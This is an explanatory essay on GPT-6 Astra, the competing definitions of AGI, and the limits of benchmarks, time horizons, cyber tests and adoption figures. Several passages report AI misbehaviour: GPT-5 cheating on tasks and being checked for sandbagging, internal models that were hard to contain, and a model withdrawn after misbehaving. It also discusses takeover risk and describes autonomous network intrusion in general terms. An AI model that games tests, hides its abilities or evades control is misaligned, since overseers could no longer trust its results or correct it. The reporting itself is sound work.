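GPT-5's scores on separate abilities are more informative than its total, because it got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the assumption behind such totals, that all intelligences can be ranked along a line with humans as a benchmark. Requiring 100 points prevents a system from making up for a missing ability with strength elsewhere, but a person with severe amnesia would also fail, and few people would say that she had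 lost her general intelligence. David Duffy, on Daily Nous, likens language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and concludes that both have general intelligence. The test also leaves out physical skills and specialized job knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly predict automation.

François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles in 2019, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. A system rates higher if it reaches greater skill or the tasks are less familiar, and lower if it needed more built-in knowledge and experience to get there. By this measure, a program that learns a game from ten matches is far more intelligent than one that reaches the same standard after a million. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can,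 as efficiently as a human can. In Scientific American's *Tests that AIs Often Fail and Humans Ace*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, gives a more practical definition, that AGI is here when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can solve and AI can't.

The ten tasks that Gary Marcus used against the singularity claim come from a bet of December 2024. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set it out, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Miles Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. The tasks are:

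- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
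- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The bettors count four of these tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert and four as testing the limits of the most proficient people. A system that does eight must therefore do at least two of the hardest four. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that almost no individual human could pass. But the bettors agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a lower score would show its absence, so a low score is a weak argument that AGI hasn't arrived.

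### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

At Astra's launch on September 3, 2026, Greg Brockman said that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term. Three days later, Jensen Huang posted a reply to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company built OpenAI's campus there, and Huang's company had supplied the chips.

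Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his claim false, but the claim conflicts with what he said earlier. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported him saying in March that AGI had already been achieved. If he was right then, Astra can't have brought it about in September. In the March exchange, the podcast host Lex Fridman supplied the billion-dollar-company test in his question. The September post contained no test, only numbers of chips.

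The AGI Society, which has its own research journal and conference, responded within a week. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, test or threshold, and checked Astra against tests researchers have proposed since Turing. The table below uses the evidence it collected and the definitions above.

| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Untested or missing | Does Astra meet it? |
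|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth (Chen and colleagues) | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of office tasks | Unwritten, practical knowledge | Yes, if weaker models already did |
| OpenAI's Charter | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep workflows | Comparison with workers across most of the economy, including physical work | Not shown |
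| Google DeepMind's levels | High scores in several fields | Percentile rank among skilled adults across a wide range of tasks | Emerging, yes; Competent, not shown |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | None in the paper, which scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 | A score on all ten, above all on memory storage | Unknown |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (ARC Prize) | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Learning any human skill outside closed games | Not shown |
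| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Marcus's estimate of one or two | A ruling by the bet's judges | No, on that estimate |
| Turing's imitation game | Only results from earlier GPT models | Astra itself | Untested |
| Lovelace Test: creating something that its designers can't explain through its design | Only results from earlier GPT models | Astra itself | Untested |

Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence doesn't yet justify saying Astra has reached AGI. It also warns against treating a missing test as a failed one. GPT-4.5 did well at the imitation game, so Astra probably would too, but that is an inference from another model. Memory storage is more uncertain, because GPT-5 scored zero on it and high marks in mathematics don't show whether a later model has improved at it.

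Astra comes closest to a surprising pass on Chollet's definition. In the harness adapted to OpenAI's models, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The foundation still doesn't call Astra AGI. It thinks an AGI should also be able to solve the puzzles in the standard harness, and the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Counting actions also leaves out a player's prior experience, which for a model includes an enormous amount of training data. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

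According to Diario TI, analysts at the consultancy Forrester rated Astra an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They acknowledge that it learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. Someone could accept all of this and still not call Astra AGI, because a system that doesn't retain what it learns between sessions would fall well short of the well-educated adult in the stricter definition.

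Five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found the proof and that Astra then helped formalize and verify it, so Astra can be credited with the formalization but not the proof. The formalization resembles the last task in the bet, though that task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* dates Marcus's estimate to September 6, so the estimate doesn't reflect this work.

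The internal model's proof would matter for a broader claim, that some AI system somewhere has reached AGI. The bet is about that claim, although its terms rule out using ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks. But the proof is evidence of great depth in only one field. To establish breadth, somebody would have to test the same system on films, novels and legal briefs.

### AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

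For years, a declaration of AGI could also have had large financial consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The two companies later agreed on a financial test, which Kahn reports tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to audit, but it doesn't measure general intelligence. A company could earn that much from a narrow product, or earn nothing from a brilliant system it wasn't allowed to sell.

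In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. A further revision, announced in April 2026, reportedly removed that condition, so the payments continue through 2030 whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes. Under those terms, Brockman's remark in September had no effect on the payments. He was also giving a personal opinion, and Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

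### What arrival would imply about takeover

Chen and colleagues argue that AGI had arrived by February 2026, but they also say that these systems don't form independent goals. Even coding agents typically act only after a user starts a task. If the claim is right, AGI in this sense still doesn't by itself imply a takeover, because a system can have broad and deep abilities without a propensity to act against people or a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

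The Charter's definition comes closer, because it includes autonomy. Companies that used such systems throughout the economy would be giving them much of the access a takeover requires. But a system can work for weeks without supervision and still pursue only the goals set by the company using it.

The concession about goals doesn't guarantee safety either, because it describes what models typically do, and typical behavior is weak evidence about rare behavior. An agent can also do harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, or because the goal itself was harmful. David Danks, one of the four authors, told Johnson that developers are building systems that can "dramatically impact the world without being mediated through a human".

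A model can be dangerous without being AGI. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity risk, and Diario TI rightly treats that rating as separate from the question of general intelligence. A model that couldn't retain anything from one week to the next would fail the test of ten abilities, but it might still be able to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a power company's software.

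## Finding out what current systems can do

People need to know what GPT-6 Astra can do, whether or not it counts as AGI. Most test results reach the public as a single number, which depends on the test conditions as well as the model. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know which model the testers used, what harness they ran it in, how many tries the model had, what help it got, whether its safeguards were on, and how people did on the same tasks.

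The choice of model matters even among the best. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped that index and set its record in mathematics, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at writing software.

How much the number of tries matters depends on the use. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries is nearly useless for running a payroll, but a burglar whose lockpick works one time in ten can keep trying until the door opens. Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards, the refusals and filters a developer adds to prevent misuse, are on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for its owner or for someone who got around them.

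### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based games. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public who weren't chosen for their puzzle skills, and reports that people can solve every game.

A language model retains only what the harness feeds back to it with each request, so the harness determines how much of its earlier reasoning Astra can use at each move. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

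| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rough cost, standard harness | Rough cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

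The two published figures are Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. The score varies widely with effort in the standard harness but never falls below 96.7% in the other. This suggests that Astra could work out the games all along and was held back by losing its reasoning between moves.

The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, because Astra had the same minimal interface as every rival and had to decide for itself what to write down. With the memory features that OpenAI designed for it, Astra reached 99.9%, which is closer to what the whole system can do.

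The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The second harness gave Astra no hints about the games and only kept what Astra had already worked out, much as a human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago. But OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported only the 99.9% score. Anyone who compared that with a rival's score from the standard harness would have credited the model with a gain that came from the change of harness.

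ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. The human players didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Paid work

Closed games reveal little about whether a system can do paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

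The human standard here is much higher than in ARC-AGI-3, because the agent has to match a professional's finished work. At 41.3%, the agent fell short on nearly six projects in ten. The score doesn't show by how much, and some clients might accept slightly worse work at a fraction of the price. It also isn't the share of remote jobs that AI can do, because a freelance project starts after somebody has worked out what they need and written it down, which is a large part of many jobs.

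Anyone who still quotes the 2.5% figure to show that AI can't do real work is using a number that is now 16 times too low. The claim that AI can do two freelance projects in five is true of Fable 5.2 but not of Astra, the model Huang credited with bringing AGI.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that the institute sets for its employees. This doesn't contradict the freelance result, because an employee who delivered professional work only two times in five, and whose employer had to check which work was acceptable, wouldn't keep the job for long.

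### Getting it right every time

Most tests measure how often a model succeeds on one try, but people who rely on a model also care whether it will succeed every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) to measure this consistency. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the team developed them from questions that some model had gotten wrong. One sample question in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

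The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only if a model was right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. A model that always failed the same few questions would score about 97% either way. The drop means that on more than a tenth of the questions, the models had the ability but didn't show it every time.

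Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a far larger gap between models and people in July, on visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (11%), and three people averaged 96.1%. Even with so few people, no plausible error in the human average could close a gap that size. Newer models may have narrowed it, since Google reports significant progress on its own exam over the past six months.

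Rewording a question, like repeating it, can change whether a model answers correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of each question. On a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the median model got 93.8% right in the original wording, 77.8% right in every wording, and 97.8% right in at least one. Someone who can check an answer and ask again gets close to the highest figure, but someone who acts on the first reply can count only on the lowest.

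Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 0.99^100 of such tasks, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it will complete about 90%. On a test of single steps, that improvement would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions well. A coding agent runs its program, sees it crash and tries again, so many of its mistakes only delay it. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes 90% of the tasks. Mistakes also cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood the assignment gets most of the later steps wrong, while one that has understood it gets most of them right. Agents therefore complete more tasks without error than the calculation predicts.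 The calculation is more accurate where an agent can't see its mistakes or can't undo them, as when it sends a payment to the wrong account.

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines an agent's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR first times people with relevant expertise on each task, then gives the same tasks to the agent and records which ones it completes. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success against the logarithm of task length. Using the logarithm makes going from one hour to two count as much as going from one minute to two.

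In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / H)))

where H is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the slope b is 0.6, an illustrative value. For p to be 80%, the exponential term must equal 0.25, so log₂(t / 16) is ln(0.25) / 0.6, or about −2.31. The task must therefore be about 2.31 doublings shorter than the horizon, which makes it about 3.2 hours long, a fifth of the horizon.

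| Success rate wanted | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The bottom row depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve, so it is more a warning than an estimate. The slope also matters. With b at 1.0, the same agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 6.1 hours, so two agents with equal 50% horizons can differ a lot in how long a task they can do reliably.

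The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take a person. People often misread them as the time the agent works alone, but the agent may finish much sooner or take longer. The figure also does not cover every kind of work that takes a person 16 hours, because METR's tasks come mostly from software, and most have answers that a computer can check.

METR's time horizon estimates rose quickly in 2026. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January interview with a METR researcher, cites Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours. But Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, and Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

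The noise came from a shortage of hard tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest METR had. Similarly, when a pupil gets nearly everything right on an exam, her teacher can't tell how good she is. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes as the upper edge of METR's range.

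*METR Time Horizons* discusses an earlier update in which METR added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. On November 20, 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

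METR also added open-ended tasks, and models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so a time horizon based on such tasks probably overstates what models can do more generally.

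Naam takes this criticism furthest in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that records from inside the companies show far shorter horizons than METR's chart. His main evidence comes from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 agents were completing 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put the 50% horizon at around three hours or less, far less than a work week.

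Naam is right that nobody should apply METR's figure to ordinary office work. But task lengths in the two datasets may not be comparable, because METR timed people on self-contained tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated how long its own research tasks would take. Someone who has worked on a program for years may do in two hours what would take a newcomer two days. Any single time horizon also averages over different kinds of work, and success rates can vary widely between them. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

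OpenAI's records, like METR's, show improvement, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been only 23% in March. They don't show how far such trends will continue.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt.

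AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger defenses, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

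Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Each model started on one machine with no login details and had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research department's network. AISI gave it only that objective. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

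Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that "every completed run" means 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated fault cut one other run short. Twelve successes in a row are impressive, but a system with a true success rate of only 78% would achieve that about one time in 20.

AISI had switched the models' safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A typical attack lasted more than half a day, which would have given a security team time to notice it and cut the attacker off. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

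An error in the router's settings also helped the models by letting them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected machines without first breaking into the ones that face outward. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but provides little evidence of how they would get one. AISI plans to test models with and without a foothold separately in the next version.

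Other conditions made the result an underestimate. AISI expects that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the result. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the test isn't proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

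A different test of GPT-6 Astra supports that caution. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. A model with a perfect record on one cyber test can therefore fail every challenge at the top level of another.

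Zero Energy shows autonomous attacks on a hardened network in a test, which puts them at the second status level. It is strong evidence about the models' capability but no evidence about their propensity to attack, because AISI told them to.

### How tests mislead

A test overstates a model's ability if the model has already seen the answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen because training data may include published exam questions. One way to check for it is to write new questions of the same kind. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) did this with 200 engineering problems about the forces in structures such as bridges, 98 from textbooks and 102 written from scratch. The strongest models did about as well on the new problems as on the textbook ones, so memorized textbook answers can't explain their scores on this test, though other subjects would need their own check.

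Reward hacking, or cheating on a task, also inflates scores. As described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025*, METR (2025) used an AI system to read GPT-5's written reasoning during testing and found many cases of cheating. METR also looked for signs that GPT-5 was doing badly on purpose to hide what it could do, and judged this unlikely.

A faulty answer key pushes scores down. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 medical questions, and all 12 missed the same 107. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the official answers to those 107 and flagged 65 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. That review may contain mistakes too, and doctors should make the final judgment. But if it is even roughly right, a perfect model would lose points on this test, and the last few percent of such scores depend more on the quality of the questions than on the models' ability.

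Some tests are designed to produce low scores at first. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 expert questions. Each was tried on leading models and kept only if none could answer it (University of Sydney, 2026). The first results, from early 2025, were therefore bound to be poor. They showed that the questions were too hard for those models, but not how much of a subject the models knew.

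Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI capped each model at 2.5 million tokens for its own February 2026 estimate of time horizons on cyber tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the earlier cap, the model would have run out of tokens long before it got in, and the testers would have recorded a failure.

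These errors don't cancel out, and which ones matter most depends on the claim. Contamination, cheating and tidy tasks all make a system look better than it is, so they matter most when judging whether it can be trusted with a job. Weak harnesses and small budgets can hide what a system can do, so they matter more when checking whether a dangerous ability exists. One genuine success shows that the ability exists, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave up too early.

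### Models that nobody outside can test

Companies finish models before they release them, so the public record always lags behind what exists. The gap may have grown. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

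Outsiders have good reason to believe that stronger internal models exist. OpenAI found its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with a model more capable than Astra, and anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model behind it. Astra's own history also supports this. Before its launch, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, which covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Anyone who judged OpenAI that summer by GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, would have badly underestimated what the company already had.

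It is unclear how much stronger the current internal models are. "Far more powerful" is unquantified and could describe a large gain in mathematics with hardly any in running a business. A published proof shows a model's best work but not how often the model failed. "Hard to contain" could mean anything from an agent that kept trying forbidden websites to one that broke out of its test environment, and outsiders can't tell which without the logs. Employees have seen evidence that the public hasn't, so their alarm deserves weight, but those who talk to reporters may be more worried than other employees.

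People can easily fill this gap with what they already believe. The public may have no evidence of a hidden superintelligence because the system is secret or because there isn't one, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that one exists. A skeptic also can't cite weaknesses in public models as proof that no stronger system exists.

Independent inspectors can narrow the gap. For its November assessment of AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, METR worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

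Until now, outsiders have been able to check a company's claims about a model after its release. Astra was secret in the summer, but outside testers had it by the autumn, so anyone could compare the company's warnings with the results. According to Axios, staff are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies do that, outsiders will have to judge the most capable systems from inspectors' reports, published results and what employees tell reporters.

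## Finding out what is in use and what it has changed

To find out how far AI has spread and what it has changed, investigators need records of use and evidence of effects, because even the best test scores don't measure these things.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an influential essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that the effects of AI will arrive slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

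They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent methods that give models new capabilities, and companies build products around those models. Individuals and firms then start using the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organizations, laws and working practices change to take full advantage of them. Narayanan applied this to programming in a July 2026 talk, which he published in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The language model belongs to the first stage and the coding agent to the second. In the third, programmers began by letting agents improvise and have since worked out more careful methods. He thinks the fourth stage has hardly begun, even though programmers took up AI earlier than most people.

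His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Early factories had one huge steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. When owners replaced the engine with an electric generator and left the rest of the factory unchanged, they gained little. The gains came once they realized that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it, so they could arrange the building around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labor laws.

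A better model speeds up only the first stage. People still have to learn to use it, and some changes require many parties to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their September 2025 guide to the essay, also in AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does.

AI may also speed up a step that wasn't causing the delay. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. If a project took 30 days, 10 of them spent coding, then making the coding ten times faster and changing nothing else would cut it to 21 days. Even instant coding would cut it only to 20. Narayanan thinks the other parts of the job are growing. His team found that over about two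 years in which agents' accuracy rose sharply, their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points, which gives firms a good reason to hesitate.

The evidence so far fits this account, but it also fits others. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't show it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Some people who expect a sudden change later also expect a slow start. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who had written AI 2027, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. All of them expected AI to spread gradually until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans.

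The same statement said that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast failed within a year, at least in mathematics, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The forecast that AI would spread gradually has held up much better, as one would expect if capability and adoption advance at different rates.

### Use inside AI companies

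An AI company can skip much of this process. Its own researchers can start using a model as soon as it works, without waiting for a finished product or a customer's approval. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their makers seem to have used before release. OpenAI has also confirmed a case in which, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, it withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after the model misbehaved, then resumed using it with better safeguards.

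This matters for the forecast of slow impact because the companies use these models for AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public deployment, since it affects which systems the public gets and when. Even if hospitals and law firms take decades to reorganize, that doesn't slow an AI company's work on its next model.

Narayanan replies that progress in a laboratory can't remove obstacles outside it. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however quickly a computer proposed the drug. This is a good answer for medicine and most of the economy, but a weaker one for work done entirely on computers. It also gives no reason to expect capabilities themselves to grow slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong,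 and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

To measure internal deployment, researchers first have to define it. Some count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favors counting any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. A publicly available version of Claude that writes Anthropic's code counts only under the second definition. That definition is better for finding out how much a company relies on AI, while the first is better for finding out what outsiders haven't seen.

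The available figures mostly measure use. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%. Neither company's figure measures how much faster research is going, and research might speed up only a little if coding was never the main source of delay.

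Outsiders have few ways to learn more. As of July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only state AI safety law in effect that covered internal use. It requires the largest developers to report on the risks of that use about every three months, but the reports go privately to a state office. The law also sets no minimum standard for the developers' safety practices. Outsiders may see even less of what companies use in the future. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release.

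### What the adoption figures count

Published figures on public use seem to conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI referred to "our 1.2 billion weekly users", according to Prime's Russian-language report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Yet only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three more figures for August 2026, based on a random sample of US employees.

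| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | OpenAI's users worldwide in a week, for any purpose | How long they use it, what for, and whether it helps |
| About 25% | US businesses that use AI, each counted once | How large the businesses are and how many of their staff use it |
| 53% | US employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | How many of them use it regularly |
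| 32% | US employees who use it a few times a week or more | Which tasks they use it for |
| 16% | US employees who use it daily | How much of the day it takes up |

All five can be true together. Many of the 1.2 billion live outside the United States or use ChatGPT only at home. The business and employee figures differ partly because a count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a car manufacturer. If a town has a factory with 97 workers and three shops with one worker each, and only the factory uses AI, then 25% of the town's businesses use AI, but 97% of its workers are employed by a business that does.

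Gallup found that 49% of employees say their organization has adopted AI tools, but a few lines later in its summary, Gallup misstates this as 49% of organizations. Since 53% of employees use AI at work, at least 4% must be using it where their employer hasn't adopted it or where they don't know that it has.

The three employee figures overlap, because anyone who uses AI daily also counts toward the 32% and the 53%. So 21% of employees use it at least a few times a year but less than a few times a week, and 47% use it less than a few times a year or never. People can quote 53% to argue that AI is everywhere or 16% to argue that it is a fad. Both figures are rising. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gave 45% and 10% for August 2025, so daily use grew by more than half in a year. Daily use also varies by industry, from 44% of employees in technology to between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries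 Gallup tracks.

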